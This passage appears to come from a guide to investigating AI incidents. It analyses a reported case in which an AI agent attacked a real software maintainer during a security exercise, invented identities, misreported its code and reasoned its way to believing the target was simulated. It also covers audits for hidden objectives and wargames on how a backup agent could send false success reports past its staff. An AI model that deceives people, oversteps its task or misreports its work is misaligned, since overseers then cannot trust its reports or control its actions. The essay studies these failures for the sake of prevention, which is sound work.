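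Written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses, and it often reveals which facts the model had noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it. But it is a mistake to accept the model's stated reasons as causes before testing them with a replay.

### Asking the model afterwards

An investigator can also stop the record at any point and question the model, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When AISI asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often said it would and then attacked anyway. Only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real.

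A model's explanation of its actions can also depend on who it expects to read it. In the package incident, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. This is one of the few direct tests of how answers change when a model has less reason to expect observation, and the result tentatively suggests concealment. But the effect is modest, and a model could also have learned to sound reassuring to an audience without having any goal in doing so.

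Confronting the model did not help much. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing in cases where it had admitted some chance of harm. In 56% of them it backtracked and said its environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. These answers contradict each other, so they cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed.

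The arguments inside the answers turn out to be more informative than the answers themselves. AISI asked whether the maintainer was real and compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that appeared in the replies:

- In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Plenty of human developers use such assistants.
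- In 34%, it argued that an exercise has to be solvable, so the maintainer must belong to it. That assumes what it sets out to prove.
- In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial. The date was correct.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that every clearly invalid argument they found from Mythos 5 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which let the attack continue. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than weaker Anthropic models did, so a lack of intelligence is a poor explanation for them.

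The longer Mythos 5 worked on the attack, the more often it also told questioners that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues had Opus 5 assess the new evidence the model had seen in that time. In 18 of 25 runs the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, in six it was neutral, and in one it favoured a link. The model was stating its belief more often even as the evidence for it weakened. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic, which found the same pattern in the package incident, calls it "biased reasoning".

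### Looking inside the model

When a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, which researchers can examine without relying on what the model writes. Anthropic used two tools to study the package incident. Natural language autoencoders turn a set of activations into a paragraph describing what it seems to represent. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

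The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. An accident report that repeats this finding should keep the word "weakly", because the autoencoders can invent things and the lens only scores single words. Anthropic gives weight to a concept when both tools indicate it, and investigators would be sensible to do the same.

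Replays seem to deserve the most weight as evidence of why a component acted, with the model's internals as a supplement until the tools improve. On the whole, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model knowing its own reasons and reporting them honestly, and in Anthropic's edited replays the stated reasons did not match the behaviour. Replays don't depend on the model's honesty in the same way.

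### Searching for a hidden objective

After a real incident, nobody knows the true reason for the AI's behavior, so it is hard to judge how good the investigators are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a model an objective they had chosen. They trained it to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where users would dislike the result. The model learned about these graders' supposed quirks from documents the researchers had written, and they also trained it not to admit the objective.

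Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, using searches of the data, tests of behaviour and tools that split activations into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the problem.

The experiment strongly supports giving investigators access, but it probably makes them look more capable than they are. The planted objective came from documents that described it, so investigators could find those documents by searching the training data. A tendency that arises because a certain kind of behaviour kept scoring well leaves no such document. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what outsiders can achieve.

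Later work has tried to make such audits easier to run and repeat. Anthropic has released an open replication of the audited model. Anthropic's "activation oracles" are language models trained to answer questions about activations in plain language, and researchers have tested whether they can find misalignment introduced by later training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models do not disclose when asked, and had an AI agent audit them. The agent did best with tools that needed only the model's answers. Tools for examining internals helped in some cases, but a tool that worked well alone did not always help the agent. Outside investigators may therefore have a better chance than the fourth team's failure suggests, if they can ask the model a very large number of varied questions.

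In the AISI case, the institute could run the models and read their full reasoning, but it lacked information about their training. Anthropic had that information and an obvious interest in the outcome. The two shared their findings and published separately on the same day. AISI is giving the transcripts and relevant access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a further review. This arrangement is much better than most accident investigators could expect from a manufacturer.

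### Which explanations survive

Lack of ability explains very little of what Mythos 5 did. When asked directly, it could tell that the attack would harm a real person. Anthropic also tested this for the package incident by showing separate copies of the model each piece of incoming evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Something about the long task kept the model from using the ability it had.

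Unclear instructions contributed. The flawed exercises left no permitted solution, and an explicit order stopped most of the replayed attacks. But unclear instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because even a clear instruction became less effective within a few turns. In the package incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity overrides its instructions.

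The model's belief that it was all a test only partly explains what it did. When told plainly that a host was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan in every replay of the package incident, although in 22% of them it went looking for a simulated way to do the same thing. But the plan led to the belief at least as much as the belief led to the plan. Models also sometimes say they are in a simulation during real work, so such statements are poor evidence in general. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found them in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to think that nothing is real.

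The evidence best fits the explanation that the behaviour is a habit rewarded in training. If so, it should also appear in other tasks, change little with the stakes and return after a reminder. AISI tested the first prediction by building 100 simulated exercises and recording how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
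|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | None |

When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 and several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. The 60% may therefore understate what Mythos 5 would do if the obstacles were smaller. GPT-5.5 also tended to cite obstacles, so its perfect score is less reassuring than it looks.

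The origin of the habit is still unproved. AISI suggests that training favoured models that reason towards whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but acknowledges that its evidence is indirect. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. The records contained examples of biased reasoning. If training had rewarded these directly, one would expect them to become more common as it went on, but they did not. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced the bias. An investigator can reasonably record "a tendency to complete the task at others' expense, probably shaped by training", but has no grounds for naming the part of the training responsible.

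Whether "a goal of its own" remains a possible explanation depends on how broadly the phrase is defined. Mythos 5 kept pursuing one outcome as routes to it closed, which meets the definition of a possible goal. But that outcome was getting the flag, which AISI had asked for. Järviniemi and colleagues think any "motivation" was likely towards finishing assigned tasks, though they say this is difficult to analyse. In its September assessment of the other incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

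The AISI runs are less clear on two of those points. iTnews reports that in one run a Mythos 5 agent left its account details where other agents on the same test could find them, and later added instructions for coordinating. The agent need not have had a separate goal to do this, since the other agents were seeking the same flag, but Anthropic's finding about coordination can't be assumed to hold for these runs.

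Mythos 5 also deceived people at length, inventing identities and giving a false account of its code when challenged. An analyst should not record this as concealment, because the maintainer controlled the software project but did not supervise the model. The published accounts do not show the model hiding its actions from AISI, whose security staff detected the activity from unusual data transfers. But a model that can keep up a false story with a maintainer could presumably do so with a supervisor, and the experiment with private notes is a small reason not to dismiss that possibility.

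In the CAST record, the entry for Mythos 5 would therefore read "assigned: retrieve the flag within the exercise" and "possible: retrieve the flag by any available route". It would list the reasons as the missing solution, the open internet, a habit that probably came from training, and a stated belief that the evidence did not support. The record would also keep concealment from supervisors, marked as unsupported but not excluded, because recommendations have to allow for whatever the investigation could not rule out.

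The newer models attacked far less often, and Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may be part of the reason. But they also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

The size of the improvement also depends on the exercise. In Anthropic's replication of the package incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's exercises, the rate for the two newer models was 1% or less. The models rank in the same order in both sets of tests, so it is fairly safe to say that Mythos 5 was the worst of the three. It is much less certain how often the newer models would take harmful actions in real work. Finding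 out will require simulations that the models do not recognise as simulations, which AISI is trying to build.

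## Checking the analysis and writing recommendations when intent is uncertain

The CAST record for Mythos 5 kept concealment as a possibility that the evidence neither supported nor excluded. Many investigations of AI components will end with similar uncertainty, and operators will still need to know what to change. Before writing recommendations, analysts should find out how much deliberate action their analysis could have missed and whether other analysts would have reached the same result.

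### A wargame about surveillance drones

The Software Engineering Institute has tried using a wargame to look for missed attacks. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes the game, in which a swarm of drones watches the perimeter of a base. One human operator supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer vision model looks for intruders.

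The defending team used STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The attacking team had only an outsider's knowledge of the system, so it used a modified version. The team chose which losses to cause, worked out what any system of this kind would have to do, and looked for attacks that would work whatever its design.

The teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked death and injury first, while the attackers ranked the loss of sensitive information first. Their lists of hazards also nearly matched, which makes sense because hazards do not depend on how engineers build the system. The defenders missed one hazard, a drone becoming uncontrollable. That omission matters for anyone using the method on AI components, because the main worry there is losing control of the component.

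The attackers proposed 21 attacks. Of these, 20 (95%) were relevant to the defenders' system, 11 (52%) were attacks the defenders had not anticipated, and 10 (48%) succeeded at least in part.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and prepare for them. The counts are consistent with this, but no team defended the same system without STPA-Sec, so the exercise cannot show how much the method helped. It is better evidence that a careful analysis can be far from complete, since the defenders knew the design and followed every step but still missed about half of the attacks the outsiders thought of. The success rate is less certain, because the recorded outcome of at least one attack was that the teams needed a practical test.

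### From outside attackers to a component inside the system

The attackers in the wargame were people outside the system, and the AI agent was among their possible targets. A component working against its own supervisors would already have access that outsiders must first obtain, and it may be able to read documents whose contents they could only guess, so it could find attack routes that no outsider would think of.

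However, the attackers had instructions to do harm, so the number of attacks they devised can't be used to estimate how often a component would attempt one. They also picked a loss and worked backwards from it, whereas a component with its own goal may cause a loss only while pursuing that goal. A team that looks for the worst possible damage may therefore miss the losses such a component would cause.

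Analysts can adapt the exercise by having the attacking team play the component. Suppose a company has an AI agent that tests its backups every night and reports the result. One morning a server fails, and staff find that the latest backup is unusable, though the agent had reported that it passed. The attacking team would receive a list of the agent's permissions, the documents the agent could read, and a goal it might have had, such as getting its nightly report accepted. The team would then look for ways to achieve that goal without alarming the staff.

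The defenders should write down their loss scenarios before they see the attackers' ideas, because afterwards it is easy to believe they had thought of everything. In a second round, the attackers should also learn about the proposed fixes and look for ways around them. If the teams disagree about whether a route would work, they can try it on a copy of the system that contains no real data.

A wargame can reveal missing scenarios, but investigators also need to check for missing evidence. Anthropic found the first three of its cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later realised the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as severe.

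The wider search is reassuring, though its second stage used a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. A report on any AI incident should describe what the investigators searched and how, because they could find no other incidents simply by searching too little.

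### How far analysts agree

Two analysts may interpret the same evidence differently. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a trial in which 30 safety practitioners learned AcciMap and CAST, applied both to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, and repeated the analysis four weeks later. To measure agreement between analysts, the researchers compared the second set of results from ten participants who had at least five years' experience in the field. They calculated the hit rate, the share of one analyst's entries that another analyst also made, and set 0.8 as the threshold for acceptable agreement.

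*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four existing studies of the South Korean Sewol ferry accident, two that used AcciMap and two that used STAMP. It measured the overlap between the causal factors that each pair of studies identified.

| Comparison | STAMP or CAST | AcciMap |
|---|---|---|
| Different analysts, Tempe crash (hit rate) | 0.57 | 0.42 |
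| The same analyst four weeks later, Tempe crash (hit rate) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Different studies, Sewol accident (overlap of causal factors) | 65% | 38% |

Analysts agreed with each other more often when using CAST than when using AcciMap, but neither method reached the threshold in the Tempe trial. The practitioners could not reliably reproduce even their own analyses. The least reliable part of AcciMap was the arrows, which show relationships between factors. The hit rate between analysts was 0.57 for placing factors on levels but only 0.27 for drawing the arrows. An AcciMap would use an arrow to show that a model's training contributed to its action, so one analyst's arrow is weak evidence that it did.

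The participants' job was in some ways easier than that of real investigators, because the researchers gave them a list of contributory factors and, for CAST, a finished control structure. But the participants had only an hour for each analysis, and few had much experience with either method. Experienced analysts with more time might agree more often, though in a real investigation they would also have to find the factors and draw the structure themselves.

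Analysts can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared participants' results with an expert analysis and judged the accuracy of AcciMap and CAST unsatisfactory. STPA has similar problems, since analysts who repeat an STPA get results that match their earlier ones only weakly to moderately.

If a company commissions only one analysis, the recommendations will also depend partly on which method the analyst prefers. In the Sewol comparison, only 8% of the causal factors overlapped between STAMP and AcciMap. The STAMP studies produced a wider range of recommendations at several levels of the system, while the AcciMap studies tended to make recommendations about the system as a whole.

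The evidence that using several analysts helps is mixed. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon tested a related method for finding risks in advance. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined results were significantly more accurate. Some of their apparent false alarms may have been credible risks that the experts had left out. But *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as correct findings.

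Analysts should combine their lists of ways in which a component could have acted deliberately, because a false alarm takes only a little time to dismiss, while a missed possibility may lead to another loss. Before anyone presents an item as a cause, the analysts should check it against logs and replays, however many of them suggested it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats differences between analysts as normal for these methods, which are meant to make judgements auditable rather than remove them. This defence is reasonable provided the analysts record their judgements. For the backup agent, two analysts could read the evidence separately and, before discussing the case, each write down the chance that the agent had a goal. If one writes 10% and the other 30%, the report should give both figures and explain the difference, because an average alone would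 hide the disagreement.

### Recommendations for an error or a goal

The investigators of the failed backup have two plausible explanations for the agent's false report. It may have been an error, in which the agent mistook a message that the backup had finished for proof that it had worked. Or it may have come from a goal, in which case the agent tended to produce whatever report the staff would accept and would find another way to do so if the company blocked this one. A habit from training counts as a goal if the agent would adapt in this way, and as an error otherwise.

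Suppose the investigators are considering two recommendations. The developer could retrain the agent on examples of honest test reports, or the company could install an independent check, a program that restores a random selection of files each night and sends the result straight to the staff. The agent would not be able to write to that program or its records.

The figures in this example are invented. Retraining would reduce recurrence by 90% if the cause was an error, but by 20% if it was a goal. The check would reduce recurrence by only 70% in either case, because it tests only some of the files and will miss some faults. The investigators put the chance that the cause was a goal at 20%, and assume that without any fix the loss would recur equally often whichever was the cause.

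| Recommendation | Reduction if it was an error | Reduction if it was a goal | Expected reduction at a 20% chance of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Independent check | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The expected reduction from retraining is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, so retraining comes out slightly ahead. Intent matters here because retraining works well under only one of the two readings.

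If *p* is the chance of a goal, retraining has an expected reduction of 90% − 70% × *p*. This equals the check's 70% when *p* is 20/70, or about 29%. Above that point, the check is better than retraining. The two analysts' estimates of 10% and 30% fall on either side of it, so their disagreement affects the recommendation.

Analysts seldom know the other figures precisely, and small changes in them matter too. If retraining reduced errors by 80% instead of 90%, the threshold would fall from 29% to 17%, and the check would be the better choice at a 20% chance that the component has a goal.

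In Anthropic's replication of the package incident, the newer Claude models' rate of harmful actions was roughly 60% lower than Mythos 5's, but in AISI's simulated exercises, Opus 5's rate was about 98% lower. These are comparisons between models, not direct measurements of retraining, but they give a rough idea of how much an estimate of a fix's effect can depend on the test. An investigator should therefore repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate for each fix and check whether the ranking of the fixes changes.

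The calculation also assumes that every recurrence is equally harmful. An agent with a goal might hide a bad backup for longer, so that the company loses more data before anyone notices. If each recurrence did three times as much damage when a goal caused it, the check would be the better choice whenever the chance of a goal was above about 12%. At a 20% chance, retraining would reduce the expected damage by 60%, and the check would still reduce it by 70%.

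### The worst case and doing both

A company that could not survive another large loss may care more about the worst outcome than the average. For every 100 losses that would otherwise recur, retraining would leave 10 if the cause was an error and 80 if it was a goal. The check would leave 30 in either case. Retraining would therefore leave 50 more losses than the check if the agent had a goal, but only 20 fewer if it had made an error. A cautious company could reasonably choose the check even though its expected reduction in losses is slightly smaller.

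The company should do both if it can afford to. Suppose the two measures work independently. If the cause is an error, retraining would leave 10 losses and the check would let through 30% of those, leaving 3. If the cause is a goal, retraining would leave 80 and the check would let through 24. With a 20% chance of a goal, the expected reduction is about 93%. The benefit is smaller if the measures tend to prevent the same losses. If they overlap completely, the pair would do only as well as the better measure for each cause, and the expected reduction would be 86%.

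Installing the check first makes sense because it can show whether retraining works. Suppose the check finds that the agent sends ten false reports a month. If retraining reduces false reports in the same proportion as losses, staff would expect about one a month afterwards if an error caused them, and about eight if a goal did. Even a few months of results could greatly change the investigators' estimate.

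This works only if the developer keeps the check's results out of training. Otherwise the agent may learn which files or faults the check tends to miss, and detecting few false reports would be poor evidence that the agent had become more honest.

### Two kinds of misleading report

A poor report on the failed backup might read: "The model fabricated a test result. The developer has retrained it and considers the matter closed." The first sentence may be true, but the report blames the model in the same way that older reports mistakenly blamed the operator. It does not explain why the agent was the staff's only source of information about the backups. If the company later buys a different model, the report will not help it avoid the same loss.

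A report can also go wrong in the opposite direction by concluding that "weaknesses in oversight, communication and safety culture contributed to an inaccurate test report." An investigator trained in systemic methods might write this because it blames nobody and looks beyond a single component. But if the agent found a new way to get its report accepted each time the company changed the procedure, this conclusion omits the most useful fact about the case. The company might then hold a workshop on communication and leave the agent with the same access.

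Vague findings also tend to produce weak recommendations. Hospital investigators using root cause analysis, for example, have often proposed the weaker kinds of remedy, and the same types of event have happened again.

Anthropic first explained its incidents as mainly operational failures, which came close to the second kind of report. In its September assessment, it still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. But it adds that secure infrastructure is only one layer of defence, and that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. It has therefore strengthened its monitoring and test environments, set requirements for outside partners, and expanded its alignment training.

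The *Incident Report* from UK AISI is also a good example. It says plainly that the agent kept pursuing its objective by deceiving people, and it admits that the institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI is now adding finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. The first two would help whatever the model believed, in line with AISI's stated principle that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits.

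To avoid both kinds of misleading report, investigators can tie each recommendation to a particular control action or feedback line, name the person responsible for it, and describe what would show that it had failed. For example, they can replace "Improve oversight of the agent" with "The head of infrastructure will send nightly restore results directly to the duty engineer," which is specific enough for somebody to check. If the engineer stops receiving results, or a restored file is found to be damaged after passing the check, the company knows the measure needs attention.

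### Wording a finding about intent

A finding has to remain useful even if the investigators later change their minds about intent. AISI's report says that AISI cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario. The report then states what AISI does know, which is that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". Later replays gave a clearer picture of what Mythos 5 knew, but AISI did not have to withdraw that description.

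A finding also needs a clearly stated scope. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had described related activity before and after those dates. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Readers can therefore see that the inquiry covered only part of what a full systemic analysis would need.

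Greenblatt also words one finding about motive carefully, writing that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The post explains that the investigators searched for such behaviour and describes a representative example of the most severe cases, so readers can judge whether they would use the same words. The post is less careful about the agents' reasons for joining the attack, which the investigators took from the agents' written reasoning. "Stated reasons" would have been safer, because an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acted.

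For the failed backup, a finding could read as follows:

On 3 March the agent reported that it had tested the previous night's backup, but the server log, which the agent cannot edit, contains no record of a test. Staff relied on the report because they had no other information about whether the backup worked. The investigators think the agent probably mistook a completion message for a successful test. In 21 of 25 replays with clearer instructions, it tested the backup properly. In the other four it tested an empty file and reported success, which suggests a possible goal of getting its report accepted. Two analysts separately put the chance of such a goal at 10% and 30%, and they disagree about how much weight to give the four replays. The investigators do not know whether the agent recognised the replays as tests. They would consider a goal more likely if the agent found further ways to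 report success without testing the backup, or if logs showed that it had read an error message before sending its report, and less likely if the test program selected an empty file by default. They recommend that the company install an independent restore check now, because it will help under either explanation, and that the developer then retrain the agent without using the check's results. They will review this finding after three months of results.

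The first paragraph would still be true if the second were wrong. It also avoids "lied" and "fabricated", which imply that the agent knew the truth, and "malfunctioned", which implies that it did not. The percentages are judgements, but they are easier to challenge than a word such as "unlikely", which readers may interpret in different ways.

Investigators should take the same care with negative findings. Anthropic's September assessment says in one place that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions", and in another that the company found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight. The second wording is better because it describes the result of a search, and successful concealment might have left nothing to find.

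If a report is due before investigators have run any replays, they can publish the first paragraph and say that they have not yet reached a conclusion about intent. Anthropic says it based its July account on a preliminary analysis so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. It could have reported the models' actions just as quickly without making claims about their beliefs.
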